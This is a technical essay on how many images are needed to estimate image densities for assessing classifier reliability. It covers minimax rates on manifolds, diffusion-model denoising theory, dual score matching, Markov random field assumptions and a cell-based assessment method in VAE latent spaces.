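The exponent $b/(2b+d)$ comes from the compromise over bandwidth in kernel estimation. The error from blurring, called the bias, was $h^2$ in Chen's analysis and is about $h^b$ for a density of smoothness *b*. (To benefit from a smoothness above 2, Berenfeld and Hoffmann combine kernels of different widths so that the leading errors cancel.) The random error is still about $1/\sqrt{n h^d}$, where $n h^d$ is roughly the number of nearby sample points. The best bandwidth makes the two errors equal, which gives

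$$h = n^{-1/(2b+d)}, \qquad e = h^b = n^{-b/(2b+d)}, \qquad n = e^{-(2+d/b)},$$

where *e* is the error and all constants are ignored.

Suppose the density is around 1, the target error is 0.1, the smoothness is 2 and there are 26 dimensions. The bias $h^2$ is 0.1 when the neighbourhood width *h* is about 0.32, and the random error is 0.1 when the neighbourhood contains 100 images. A neighbourhood of that width holds only about $0.32^{26}$ of the data, or one part in $10^{13}$, so getting 100 images into it takes about $10^{15}$ images in all.

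The same calculation for four of Pope and colleagues' dimension estimates gives the following sample sizes.

| Intrinsic dimension | Where the estimate comes from | Images needed for *e* = 0.1, *b* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | lowest for MNIST | $10^{5.5}$, about 320,000 |
| 13 | highest for MNIST, lowest for CIFAR-10 | $10^{8.5}$, about 320 million |
| 26 | lowest for ImageNet, highest for CIFAR-10 | $10^{15}$ |
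| 43 | highest for ImageNet | $10^{23.5}$ |

MNIST has 70,000 images and the standard ImageNet training set has about 1.3 million. LAION-5B, one of the largest public collections, lists nearly 6 billion images, about 170,000 times too few for 26 dimensions. Narrower domains require fewer images, but still too many. Chest X-rays, with an estimated dimension of 20, would require $10^{12}$ images.

Cameras on cars could collect the images automatically. A camera that takes 30 frames a second records about 950 million frames in a year, so a million cars driving nonstop would record roughly $10^{15}$ in that time. However, the theorems assume independent samples, and consecutive frames are nearly identical. For 43 dimensions, the same fleet would have to drive for more than 300 million years.

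All of these figures depend on constants that nobody knows for real images, but the rate of improvement doesn't depend on them. Once this rate applies, halving the error multiplies the required sample by $2^{2+d/b}$. For a smoothness of 2, that is a factor of about 33,000 at 26 dimensions and 12 million at 43. Even an assessor who started with a fairly good estimate would need far more images to improve it substantially.

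A better method than kernel smoothing would have the same problem, for much the same reason as with the bump in the sheet. A density with a smoothness of 2 can rise by 0.1 within a neighbourhood of width 0.32 and return to normal outside it. In 26 dimensions there are about $10^{13}$ such neighbourhoods, and the density could be slightly higher or lower in each one independently. A million images leave nearly all of them empty. A method that assumes only smoothness and low dimension cannot infer the density in an empty neighbourhood from the density in the others.

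### How smooth the density would have to be

An optimist could reply that the density may be much smoother than this. In the formula, the required sample depends on the ratio of dimension to smoothness, $d/b$, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. A million images give an error of 0.1 when $2 + d/b$ is 6, so *b* must be at least a quarter of *d*, which is 6.5 for 26 dimensions and about 10.8 for 43.

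A smoothness of 6.5 means that the density has bounded derivatives up to the sixth order, and that the sixth-order derivatives differ between two points by at most a constant times the square root of the distance between them. In 26 dimensions, a function has 906,192 different partial derivatives of order six or less (counting the function itself). All of them would have to stay moderate in size everywhere on the manifold. The manifold itself would need a smoothness of at least 7.5, since a density on a manifold of smoothness *s* can have a smoothness of at most *s* − 1.

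Nobody has shown whether the density of any collection of photographs is this smooth. Berenfeld and Hoffmann give a way to choose the bandwidth without knowing the smoothness, though it increases the error bound by a logarithmic factor. Their method compares estimates at several bandwidths and chooses the widest bandwidth whose estimate agrees with those at all narrower bandwidths, within the range expected from chance. An assessor could therefore benefit from a very smooth density without knowing in advance that it is smooth. But the remaining error depends on the true smoothness, so anyone who wants to state that error has to assume a value for the smoothness or justify one by other means.

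### A more forgiving measure of error

So far, we have measured the error in the density at one point. The Wasserstein distance penalizes local errors less, because it measures how far probability has to move. If an estimate is too high in one small neighbourhood and too low in the next, moving probability by about one bandwidth corrects it. The error is therefore multiplied by $h = n^{-1/(2b+d)}$, which changes the exponent from $b/(2b+d)$ to $(b+1)/(2b+d)$. This is the rate for density estimation in the results of Tang and Yang and of Zhang and colleagues. The sample size required for an error of $e$ becomes $e^{-(2b+d)/(b+1)}$.

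| Smoothness *b* | Density at a point, *d* = 26 | Density at a point, *d* = 43 | Wasserstein, *d* = 26 | Wasserstein, *d* = 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10^{28}$ | $10^{45}$ | $10^{14}$ | $10^{22.5}$ |
| 2 | $10^{15}$ | $10^{23.5}$ | $10^{10}$ | $10^{15.7}$ |
| 4 | $10^{8.5}$ | $10^{12.8}$ | $10^{6.8}$ | $10^{10.2}$ |
| 8 | $10^{5.3}$ | $10^{7.4}$ | $10^{4.7}$ | $10^{6.6}$ |

All entries are for an error of 0.1 and ignore constants. The two halves of the table are not strictly comparable, because the error is measured in density on the left and in distance on the right, with units chosen so that the data are about one unit across.

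With a smoothness of 2, the number of images required at 26 dimensions falls from $10^{15}$ to $10^{10}$, which is close to the size of the largest collections. For MNIST's range of 7 to 13 dimensions, it falls to between about 5,000 and 460,000. The improvement is smaller when the number of images is fixed. A million images reach an error of 0.1 only if the smoothness is at least 5 for 26 dimensions (instead of 6.5) or 9.25 for 43 (instead of 10.8).

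Smoothness matters in Wasserstein distance too. Block, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation Using Wasserstein Distances*, discuss the simplest estimate, which gives equal probability to every image in the sample and none to any other. Its error shrinks like $n^{-1/d}$, so an error of 0.1 would require $10^{26}$ images at 26 dimensions. They prove the same rate for generative adversarial networks that train on the Wasserstein distance.

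Having to locate the manifold does not slow convergence in this measure. In Tang and Yang's result, the error from the manifold shrinks as $n^{-s/d}$, where the manifold's smoothness *s* is at least *b* + 1. Since $s/d$ is then larger than $(b+1)/(2b+d)$, this error shrinks faster than the error from the density. For a density of smoothness 2, the smallest allowed *s* is 3, and finding the manifold to within 0.1 then requires about $10^{8.7}$ images at 26 dimensions and $10^{14.3}$ at 43. Both numbers are below the table's figures for the density, though not by much.

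Tang and Yang prove that when data lie on an unknown manifold and error is measured in total variation distance, no method's worst-case error goes to zero, even with unlimited data. An estimated manifold will generally differ slightly from the true one, so the estimated distribution gives probability zero to a set whose true probability is 1, as with the noisy and noiseless turntable pictures.

They treat the two distances as members of one family, each of which compares the averages that two distributions give to a set of test functions. The smoother these functions are, the easier the distribution is to estimate. When their smoothness is at least *d*/2, the error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ whatever the dimension, so a few hundred images might be enough. But a classifier's failure indicator is not smooth, because it jumps between 0 and 1, so accuracy in Wasserstein distance does not carry over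 directly to the probability of misclassification.

Tang and Yang cite a result that, if Gaussian noise of a fixed size affects every pixel, the error in locating the manifold shrinks no faster than $1/\log n$, where $n$ is the number of images. At that rate, halving the error requires squaring the number of images, for example from a million to a trillion. The noiseless rates return if the noise gets smaller as the sample grows, but taking more pictures does not reduce a camera's noise.

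This objection is weaker than it looks, because a deployed classifier receives the noisy images. An assessor therefore needs the distribution of those images and does not need to recover the clean ones. Yakovlev and colleagues estimate the score of the noisy distribution, and the exponent does not collapse for that target.

### The constants

The sample sizes in both tables are calculated with every constant set to 1. The constants in the published bounds are far from 1 and depend on the dimension. In Berenfeld and Hoffmann's bound on the random error, the required sample size is proportional to $4^d$ times the volume of a *d*-dimensional ball of radius 1, among other factors. At 26 dimensions this product is about $2 \times 10^{12}$.

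The pixel dimension *D* is no longer in the exponent, but it still affects how well a network can provably approximate the score. Zhang and colleagues' bound on the squared error includes a factor of up to $D^{2b+d+2}$, even for a gently curved manifold. They describe this dependence as polynomial, and it improves on earlier constants that grew exponentially with *D*. But with dimension *d* = 26 and smoothness *b* = 2, the factor is $D^{32}$, or about $10^{166}$ for an ImageNet photograph. Their network also needs a number of non-zero weights that grows like $\epsilon^{-d/b}$, where *ε* is the target approximation error. For a target of 0.1, this is $10^{13}$, before constants.

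The guarantee of Yakovlev and colleagues requires a minimum sample size that depends on the noise level raised to a very high power. For 26 dimensions and a smoothness of 2, the power is 160. If the noise level is 0.1, on a scale where every clean image has a length of at most 1, the sample must exceed roughly $10^{160}$. Greater smoothness improves the rate but makes this condition much stricter. At a smoothness of 6.5, the power is about 3.6 million. These numbers probably reflect the method of proof more than they reflect diffusion models, but they mean that the theorems give no guarantee for a sample of realistic size.

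Curvature matters for the same reason. The kernel bound applies only when the bandwidth is less than half the reach, since a wider kernel may include images from another fold of the manifold. The bandwidth of 0.32 in the example therefore requires a reach of at least 0.63. If the reach were 0.1, the bandwidth would have to be below 0.05, and a dataset would need nearly $10^{36}$ images to have 100 in a neighbourhood of that size.

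Block and colleagues found a sign of this problem in real data. They drew samples of between 32 and 2,048 images of the digit 7 from MNIST and measured the Wasserstein distance between pairs of samples of equal size. If the theoretical rate applied, these distances would fall along a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Distances measured in pixel space did not, but the line was much straighter when distances were approximated along the manifold, by adding up short steps between neighbouring images. They conclude that the manifold of 7s probably comes close to itself in pixel space. The experiment covers only one digit and small samples, but it suggests that a formula for large samples may not describe datasets of this size. If so, the figures in the tables could be too high or too low.

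### What a worst case leaves open

A minimax lower bound shows that every method does badly on at least one distribution in a class, though it may be a different distribution for each method. It does not show that the density of photographs is one of the hard ones to estimate. The bound is large because the class includes densities with independent bumps in trillions of neighbourhoods, and there is no particular reason to think that images have such a density.

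Estimating a density in a few dozen dimensions can be feasible if the density has extra structure. If the distribution on a flat 26-dimensional manifold happened to be Gaussian, 377 numbers would describe it (26 averages and 351 variances and covariances), and a few thousand images would give a good estimate. A nearly flat density would also be easy to estimate, because even a wide kernel would introduce little bias. Image densities are unlikely to be this simple, but they might have other regularities that smoothness and dimension do not capture. For example, each pixel might depend mainly on nearby pixels.

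The pessimist can accept all this and still object that an assessor needs reasons to trust an estimate. Suppose a method happens to estimate the density of some image collection accurately from a million images. If the assessor knows only that the density is twice differentiable and the data have 26 dimensions, those images are also compatible with many other densities, for which the estimate would be wrong. Collecting more images of the same kind would rule out few of them. The argument from minimax rates therefore shows that low dimension and moderate smoothness are not enough to justify confidence in an estimate, though it does not show that accurate estimation is impossible.

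## The view that image densities can be learned without low dimension

The minimax argument applies to methods that assume only smoothness and low dimension. Neural networks make much narrower assumptions through their inductive bias. Some researchers hold that this bias suits photographs so well that networks can learn image densities from a realistic number of samples, whatever the intrinsic dimension. Others argue that the densities can be learned because distant pixels in an image are nearly independent given the pixels between them. The case for inductive bias comes from diffusion models and relies on a mathematical link between removing noise from images and estimating their density.

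### How denoising leads to a density

Take a clean image *x* and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation *σ* to every pixel, which gives a noisy image *y*. The density of noisy images is a blurred version of the density *p* of clean ones:

$$p_\sigma(y) = \int p(x)\, g_\sigma(y-x)\, dx,$$

where $g_\sigma$ is the density of the noise. A diffusion model needs the score, the gradient of $\log p_\sigma(y)$. The gradient of the Gaussian $g_\sigma(y-x)$ with respect to *y* is the Gaussian itself multiplied by $(x-y)/\sigma^2$, so

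$$\nabla p_\sigma(y) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\int (x-y)\, p(x)\, g_\sigma(y-x)\, dx.$$

Dividing both sides by $p_\sigma(y)$ turns the left side into the score. On the right, $p(x)\,g_\sigma(y-x)/p_\sigma(y)$ is, by Bayes' rule, the density of the clean image given the noisy one, so the integral becomes an average over the clean images that could have produced *y*:

$$\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[x \mid y] - y}{\sigma^2}.$$

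This is the Tweedie–Miyasawa identity. The average $\mathbb{E}[x \mid y]$ is also the estimate of the clean image with the smallest expected squared error. A network that learns to remove noise with the least squared error therefore learns the score, without computing a density.

Suppose a picture has a single pixel that is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, and *σ* is 0.3. If the noisy value is 0.6, white is about three times as likely as black, so the best guess is 0.75. The score is (0.75 − 0.6)/0.09, or about 1.7. It is positive because the density of noisy values rises from 0.6 towards 1.

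The scores at all noise levels together determine a density $p_\theta$ for clean images. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations*, measure its error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of $\log(p(x)/p_\theta(x))$ over images drawn from the true density. They start from a 2021 theorem by Song and colleagues, which bounds the divergence by the error in the estimated score $s_\theta$:

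$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta) \le \int_0^\infty \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\nabla \log p_\sigma(y) - s_\theta(y)\big\|^2\, \sigma\, d\sigma.$$

By the identity, the error in the score is the difference between the outputs of the best possible denoiser $f^\star$ and the network $f_\theta$, divided by $\sigma^2$. The remaining error of the best denoiser is uncorrelated with that difference, since nothing in *y* predicts it. The mean squared errors (MSE) therefore add up, and the average squared difference is the network's error minus the smallest possible error. Substituting this gives

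$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, p_\theta) \le \int_0^\infty \big(\mathrm{MSE}(f_\theta,\sigma^2) - \mathrm{MSE}(f^\star,\sigma^2)\big)\, \sigma^{-3}\, d\sigma.$$

A network that denoises almost as well as the best possible denoiser at every noise level thus has a density close to the true one. The factor $\sigma^{-3}$ makes the requirement strictest at low noise. A small Kullback–Leibler divergence, unlike a small Wasserstein distance, also guarantees a small total variation distance. But the bound cannot be used to check a model of photographs, because nobody knows the best possible denoiser's error on them.

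### Two networks trained on different faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested whether the learned density depends on the particular images in the training sample. They reduced the celebrity faces in CelebA to 80 × 80 pixels, removed near-duplicates and drew two sets with no image in common. They trained a denoising network with 7.6 million parameters on each set, and repeated this with sets of increasing size, from a single image to 100,000. Each pair of networks then generated faces from the same starting noise.

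With up to 100 training images, each network produced near-copies of faces from its own set. With 1,000, the results still resembled training images but had distorted regions. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces that resembled no image in either training set. A network trained on one image also denoised new faces poorly, while one trained on 100,000 denoised them as well as the faces in its training set.

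The result also holds for bedroom images and for a second architecture. Networks trained on separate sets of 100,000 bedroom photographs converged. So did networks of a different type, with 700,000 parameters, trained on 20,000 bedroom pictures of 32 × 32 pixels. But the networks do not always agree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues show one pair of faces that start from the same noise, separate about halfway through generation and end up as different people.

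They also measured how the amount of data needed grows with resolution, enlarging the network along with the images. They judged whether there was enough data by the gap in denoising performance between training images and new ones. Going from 40 × 40 to 80 × 80 pixels required many more additional images than going from 80 × 80 to 160 × 160, although the second step adds four times as many pixels. They attribute this to fine detail taking less data to learn once the coarse content of an image is known.

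With a smoothness of 2 and an error of 0.1, the kernel formula requires between 3 million and $10^{15}$ images for CelebA's estimated 9 to 26 dimensions. The comparison is loose, because the formula concerns the distance from the true density, while two networks can agree with each other and share the same error. Still, the networks' results stopped depending on which images were sampled at a sample size where a kernel estimate in 26 dimensions would mostly reflect that choice.

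### Shrinkage in a basis adapted to the image

Kadkhodaie and colleagues explain this by looking at what a trained network does to one noisy image. Their networks contain no additive constants, so close to any given input the network acts as a linear map. If the matrix of that map is symmetric, which is approximately true, its output is

$$f(y) = \sum_k \lambda_k(y)\, \langle y, e_k(y)\rangle\, e_k(y).$$

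The $e_k$ are patterns the same size as the image that form an orthogonal basis. The inner product $\langle y, e_k\rangle$ is the amount of pattern *k* in the noisy image, and $\lambda_k$ is the fraction of it that the network keeps. Both the patterns and the fractions change from image to image.

If a clean image contains an amount *c* of some pattern and the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the ideal fraction for a denoiser to keep is $c^2/(c^2+\sigma^2)$. This is 0.9 for a pattern three times as strong as the noise and 0.1 for one a third as strong. If *M* patterns are stronger than the noise, the squared error is roughly $M\sigma^2$ from the noise left in those patterns, plus the sum of the squared amounts of the weaker patterns, which the denoiser removes. Denoising therefore works well in a basis where a few patterns make up nearly the whole image.

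For faces, the patterns are ripples that run along the contours and fill the smooth areas, with finer ripples receiving smaller fractions. Kadkhodaie and colleagues call this a geometry-adaptive harmonic basis. They propose that denoising networks are biased towards such bases, and that the networks learn photographs from few examples because these bases can represent photographs with few patterns. They tested this by training networks on images for which the best possible result is known from theory.

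The first kind were artificial pictures made of smooth regions with smooth boundaries. Oscillating patterns that follow the boundaries are known to form a nearly optimal basis for such pictures. If *α* measures how smooth the regions and boundaries are, the smallest achievable squared error shrinks like $\sigma^{2\alpha/(\alpha+1)}$ as the noise level *σ* decreases. Networks trained on 100,000 of these pictures came close to this rate at each value of *α* tested. Even if the rates match, the error could exceed the optimum by a constant factor, and the bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence would include all of that excess.

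The second kind were pictures of a disc that varied in position, size, and foreground and background brightness, so they form a five-dimensional manifold. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps the five patterns that correspond to small changes in these numbers, and its squared error is $5\sigma^2$. The network kept these patterns, but it also kept ripples around the disc's edge and across the background, and it kept more of them as the noise decreased. Its error was therefore above the optimum, although the low-dimensional view implies that such data should be easy. Even one superfluous pattern, kept in full at every noise level, adds $\sigma^2$ to the error, which makes the integral in the bound infinite and the bound uninformative.

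In a third test, Kadkhodaie and colleagues rearranged the pixels of 100,000 faces, using the same random permutation for every face. The best possible denoiser does as well on these pictures as on ordinary faces, since it can put the pixels back in order, remove the noise and scramble the result again. The trained network did much worse on them than on ordinary faces.

This result is hard to explain by dimension alone. Permuting the pixels of every image in the same way leaves the distances between images unchanged, so it changes neither the intrinsic dimension of the faces nor the smoothness of their density. A kernel estimate would be as accurate as before. The network's success on ordinary faces must therefore depend partly on the arrangement of the pixels, which the minimax rates do not depend on.

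The explanation is incomplete as a theory because Kadkhodaie and colleagues do not formally define the class of harmonic bases, and so have no theorem on how many photographs a network needs.

### Dual score matching

An assessor needs the probabilities of particular kinds of image, and a diffusion model provides them only indirectly. In principle, integrating the score along a path from one image to another recovers the log density up to a constant. But a network learns the score only where it has training data, and a path between two very different groups of images may cross a region without any data.

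*Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) demonstrates the problem with learning only the score. Its example is an equal mixture of two Gaussians in 1,000 dimensions, both centred on zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 4. Nearly all samples lie close to one of two spheres, one four times as wide as the other, with almost none between them. A model that learned only the score from 100,000 samples had the right gradient of the log density near each sphere but the wrong difference in log density between the spheres, and that difference depended on the network's random starting values.

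Their remedy uses the noise level as an additional direction. With enough noise the two groups merge, so a path can lead from one group up to high noise and back down to the other without leaving the region that contains data. The network takes a noisy image *y* and the noise variance $t = \sigma^2$, and returns an energy $U_\theta(y,t)$, an estimate of $-\log p(y \mid t)$. Training fits both of its derivatives. The first objective is the usual denoising one:

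$$\ell_{\text{space}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\nabla_y U_\theta(y,t) - \frac{y-x}{t}\Big\|^2.$$

The second concerns the change in energy as the noise increases. The negative log density of *y* given *x* is $\|y-x\|^2/2t + (D/2)\log(2\pi t)$, where *D* is the pixel dimension. Differentiating with respect to *t* gives a target that, like the first, requires only the clean image and its noisy version:

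$$\ell_{\text{time}} = \mathbb{E}\,\Big(\partial_t U_\theta(y,t) - \frac{D}{2t} + \frac{\|y-x\|^2}{2t^2}\Big)^2.$$

Guth and colleagues multiply the first objective by $t/D$ and the second by $(t/D)^2$ so that neither depends on the units of the data. They then add them over a wide range of noise levels.

Matching derivatives leaves one constant unknown, and the density integrates to 1 only if that constant is correct. At the highest noise level, the image contributes very little, so the noisy images follow almost exactly a Gaussian distribution with average energy $(D/2)\log(2\pi e\,t_{\max})$. Guth and colleagues add a constant to the network's energy function so that its average at this noise level equals that value. The second objective relates the energies across noise levels, so the same constant also normalises the density of clean images, at least approximately.

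In the example with two Gaussians, this method recovered the true log density, but the model in that test was a mixture of two bell-shaped terms, so it already had the right form. For images, Guth and colleagues compute the energy as half the inner product of *y* with the output of a standard denoising network, a design meant to preserve that network's inductive bias. The resulting model removes noise as well as the original network or slightly better, except at the lowest noise levels. It computes the probabilities of 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while the usual method for a diffusion model takes more than three hours.

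On ImageNet64, a version of ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, the model scores 3.36 bits per dimension. This score is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability that the model gives to a new image, divided by 12,288, the number of values stored for each image. ("Dimension" here means one of these values, not an intrinsic dimension.) If the model is correctly normalised, a compression program based on it could store an average image in about 5,200 bytes instead of 12,288.

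Guth and colleagues list seven earlier models with scores between 2.99 and 3.81, where lower is better. They warn that the method of downsizing the images, the treatment of integer pixel values and the type of estimate can each shift a score by half a bit or more. The comparison therefore shows that their model is competitive, but not where it ranks. Even an exact score would not reveal the size of the model's error, because the score is the sum of that error and the unknown entropy of the images.

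To test convergence, they split the ImageNet64 training images into two halves, trained one model on *N* images from each half, and compared the log probabilities that the two models assigned to all 2*N* images. With 10 or 100 images per model, the two log probabilities for an image differed widely. The difference shrank as *N* grew, and at 100,000 the two values were nearly equal for every image. The most probable images needed the most data to reach this agreement. This is a stronger test than the experiment with faces because it compares the densities directly, rather than the pictures generated from them, and uses a much more varied collection. The agreement shows that the estimate no longer depends on the sample, but it doesn't show that the estimate is correct.

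Guth and colleagues do not attribute this convergence to low dimension, because the local dimension they measured around some images is nearly as high as the number of pixels. They conclude that image densities must have some further regularity that nobody has yet described.

Zilberstein, Segarra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems*, extend the method to noise that is stronger in some parts of an image than in others. In one test, they added noise to a central square and used the model to estimate the square's size and the noise's strength by comparing the probability of the image under each possible setting. The estimates were close to the true values, whereas a model trained without the second objective failed. This is good evidence that the second objective makes densities comparable across noise settings, but only indirect evidence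 about the relative density of two different clean images, which an assessor needs to know.

### Independence between distant pixels

A different argument relies on an explicit assumption about images instead of the unexplained preferences of networks. Vandermeulen, Tai and Aragam (2024), in *Dimension-independent rates for structured neural density estimation*, assume that two distant parts of an image are independent given a wide enough band of pixels between them. The distant parts may still be related, as long as the band contains all the information that one part provides about the other.

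Statisticians represent such assumptions by a graph with one node per pixel, and call the result a Markov random field. If every path from one group of pixels to another passes through a third group, the first two are independent given the third. A clique is a set of pixels that are all directly connected to one another. By a theorem of Hammersley and Clifford, a positive density that satisfies the assumption is a product of functions that each depend on a single clique:

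$$p(x) = \prod_{C} \psi_C(x_C).$$

If three pixels lie in a row and the outer two are independent given the middle one, their density is a function of the first and second pixels times a function of the second and third. With ten divisions per pixel, this means learning two tables of 100 cells each instead of one table of 1,000. In a large image the reduction is enormous, because every photograph in the sample provides an example of every clique.

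The convergence rate therefore depends on $r$, the number of pixels in the largest clique. Vandermeulen and colleagues measure the error by $\int |p - \hat p|$, which is twice the total variation distance. They assume that the density is positive everywhere and changes at most in proportion to distance, which corresponds to a smoothness of 1. The best possible error then shrinks like $n^{-1/(2+r)}$, up to logarithmic factors, compared with $n^{-1/(2+D)}$ without the graph. The method that achieves this rate is too slow to run. They prove the somewhat worse rate $n^{-1/(4+r)}$ for a neural network that minimises a squared error.

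For greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures, they suggest connecting all pixels up to two steps apart, counting diagonal steps. The largest cliques are then blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, so *r* is 9. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 requires

$$n = 0.1^{-(2+9)} = 10^{11}$$

images with the best method and $10^{13}$ with the neural network. (The paper also states a network rate of $n^{-1/9}$ for this graph, but with *r* = 9 its own theorem gives $n^{-1/13}$.) Without the graph, the 1,024 pixels would require $10^{1026}$ images. The assumption removes nearly all of the difficulty, and yet $10^{11}$ is more than a million times the 60,000 images in CIFAR-10.

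The evidence for such small cliques is thin. Vandermeulen and colleagues plotted pairs of pixel values from 100 random CIFAR-10 images, then did the same using only images in which a neighbouring pixel was close to its median value. The correlations became much weaker, and two pixels four columns apart looked independent. But pairs of pixels can look independent while larger regions remain related. For example, the two eyes in a portrait usually have the same colour, and that colour can't be inferred from a two-pixel-wide strip of the nose between them.

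Connecting pixels over longer distances makes the assumption more plausible but greatly increases the number of images needed. For a photograph of 640 × 427 pixels, Vandermeulen and colleagues discuss a graph that connects pixels up to six steps apart. If diagonal steps are allowed, its largest cliques are blocks of 7 × 7 pixels, so *r* is 49 and the same calculation gives $10^{51}$ images. Colour also raises the number, from $10^{11}$ to $10^{29}$ for 3 × 3 blocks, because each block then contains 27 values instead of 9.

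Also, only the exponents of the rates are independent of image size. In the proof for neural networks, the error bound includes a constant raised to the number of cliques minus one. If the cliques are blocks of 3 × 3 pixels, a 32 × 32 image has 900 of them, so even a constant of 2 would contribute a factor of about $10^{270}$.

Vandermeulen and colleagues present their assumption as a complement to the manifold hypothesis. Nearby pixels depend strongly on each other, which reduces the dimension within each block. Distant pixels are nearly independent, so the blocks do not have to be learned jointly. A 3 × 3 block containing a single edge has about four degrees of freedom, counting contrast and average brightness. If the rate depended on those four instead of the nine pixels, the required sample would fall from $10^{11}$ to $10^{6}$ images. Vandermeulen and colleagues do not prove such a rate,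 and they leave combining the two assumptions to future research.

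## The view that a compressed representation is enough

An assessor may not need the density of images in pixel space. A few numbers might describe a picture's content, such as whether it shows a red or a green light, well enough to estimate how common each kind of picture is. Zhao and colleagues built a complete assessment method around this idea. They developed it on two-dimensional data, which need no compression. For images, they estimate the operational profile in a latent space, the lower-dimensional space into which an encoder network compresses each picture.

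### Adding up the cells

The method divides the input space into *m* small cells. Let $Op_i$ be the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and $\lambda_i$ the probability that the classifier mislabels an input from that cell. The probability of misclassification per input is then

$$\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{m} Op_i\,\lambda_i.$$

This sum is exact because it only splits the integral over the operational profile into pieces. The approximations arise when the assessor estimates the two numbers for each cell.

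All inputs in a cell should have the same correct label, so the cells must be smaller than the gap between classes. Yang and co-authors observed in 2020 that, in the image datasets they studied, images with different labels are at least some minimum distance apart, measured as the largest difference in any one coordinate. Zhao and colleagues rely on this observation. They estimate the gap from the closest differently labelled points in the dataset and choose a slightly smaller cell. A denser dataset tends to contain closer pairs, so more data can mean smaller and more numerous cells. Halving the side of a cell multiplies the number of cells by 4 in two dimensions and by 65,536 in sixteen.

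To estimate $Op_i$, they fit a kernel density estimate to the data and multiply its value at the centre of the cell by the cell's volume. To estimate $\lambda_i$, they draw points uniformly from the cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong. They take the cell's correct label from any labelled data inside it. If those labels conflict, they set the failure rate to 1. If the cell is empty, they treat the classifier's most frequent output within the cell as correct.

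Both estimates are uncertain. Let $p_i$ and $f_i$ be the estimates of $Op_i$ and $\lambda_i$, and let $u_i$ and $v_i$ be their variances. Zhao and colleagues treat all the estimates as independent, so the overall estimate and its variance are

$$\hat\lambda = \sum_i p_i f_i,$$

$$V = \sum_i \big(u_i f_i^2 + v_i p_i^2 + u_i v_i\big).$$

If *λ* is roughly normally distributed, an upper bound with confidence $1-\alpha$ is

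$$U_{1-\alpha} = \hat\lambda + z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

where $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the corresponding quantile of the standard normal distribution, 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

### Results in two dimensions

The main example comes from a public challenge by the engineering company Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a unit square, each with one of two labels, which could stand for red and green lights. The estimated gap between the classes is 0.004013. Dividing the square into cells with sides of 0.004 gives a 250 × 250 grid, or 62,500 cells. The estimated probability of misclassification is 0.0049, while the classifier's error on test data is 0.018.

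These two figures should agree more closely, because Zhao and colleagues assume that their data are a random sample from the operational profile, which would make the test error an unbiased estimate of *λ*. They attribute the low figure to the classifier's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. Another possible explanation is the vote in empty cells. If the classifier mislabels every point in an empty cell, the vote produces the wrong label and the cell's failure rate is recorded as zero.

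Two more synthetic datasets fit this explanation but do not prove it. On the sparse dataset, the estimate was 0.0083 and the test error was 0.080, about ten times higher. On the dense one, the estimate was 0.0052 and the test error was 0.0079. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the vote fails wherever the classifier does worse than chance, and they suggest paying people to label those regions.

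The published confidence bound of 0.004899 also needs correcting, because Zhao and colleagues multiplied 1.96 by the variance instead of its square root. The variance in the main example is 0.000004, so the standard deviation is 0.002 and the formula gives a bound of about 0.0088. Even that is probably too low, because the cells' probabilities are far from independent. The kernel's bandwidth is 0.2, or 50 cells, so an unrepresentative sample shifts the estimates for thousands of neighbouring cells in the same direction. Zhao and colleagues concede that independence is hard to justify and say they assume it mainly to keep the mathematics tractable.

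### Variational autoencoders

For images, they replace pixel space with the latent space of a variational autoencoder (VAE). Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, had already proposed this kind of model for testing and monitoring classifiers. It consists of two networks. The encoder turns an image *x* into a Gaussian distribution $Q(z \mid x)$ over a short list of numbers *z*, the image's code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. Training minimises

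$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[-\mathbb{E}_{z \sim Q(z \mid x)} \log P(x \mid z) + \mathrm{KL}\big(Q(z \mid x)\,\|\,P(z)\big)\Big].$$

The first term penalises decoded images that differ from the originals. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that pulls the codes towards a standard Gaussian distribution $P(z)$.

This second term gives the latent approach an advantage. If the codes of all images followed the standard Gaussian exactly, the assessor would know their density without estimating it. But Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2020), in *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers*, explain that the codes may not follow it, even when the decoder reproduces every image perfectly. To correct this, they use Dai and Wipf's method of training a second autoencoder on the codes of the first.

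A test by Byun and Rayadurgam shows the mismatch. They trained an autoencoder with eight latent variables on MNIST and divided each variable into three sections of equal probability under the standard Gaussian, giving $3^8 = 6{,}561$ cells. If the codes followed the Gaussian, the 60,000 training images would leave fewer than one cell empty on average. The images left about 735 cells empty, or 11%. Some of these cells may be empty because Byun and Rayadurgam used only the mean of each image's code, which narrows the spread.

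Zhao and colleagues fit a kernel density estimate to the codes instead of relying on the Gaussian. Sample size is then a problem again, though a milder one. For an error of 0.1 and a smoothness of 2, the formula used earlier gives a million images for 8 dimensions and $10^{10}$ for 16. A density close to a Gaussian would need far fewer, but nobody has shown how close the density of the codes is.

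### Results for images

Zhao and colleagues compressed MNIST to 8 dimensions and CIFAR-10 to 16, then divided each compressed space into cells, of size 0.1 for MNIST and 0.125 for CIFAR-10. If each latent coordinate runs from 0 to 1, as these sizes suggest, there are $10^8$ cells for MNIST and $8^{16}$, or about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$, for CIFAR-10. Testing one CIFAR-10 cell took 6.74 seconds, so testing all of them would take about 60 million years. They therefore ranked the cells by estimated probability and tested only the most probable ones.

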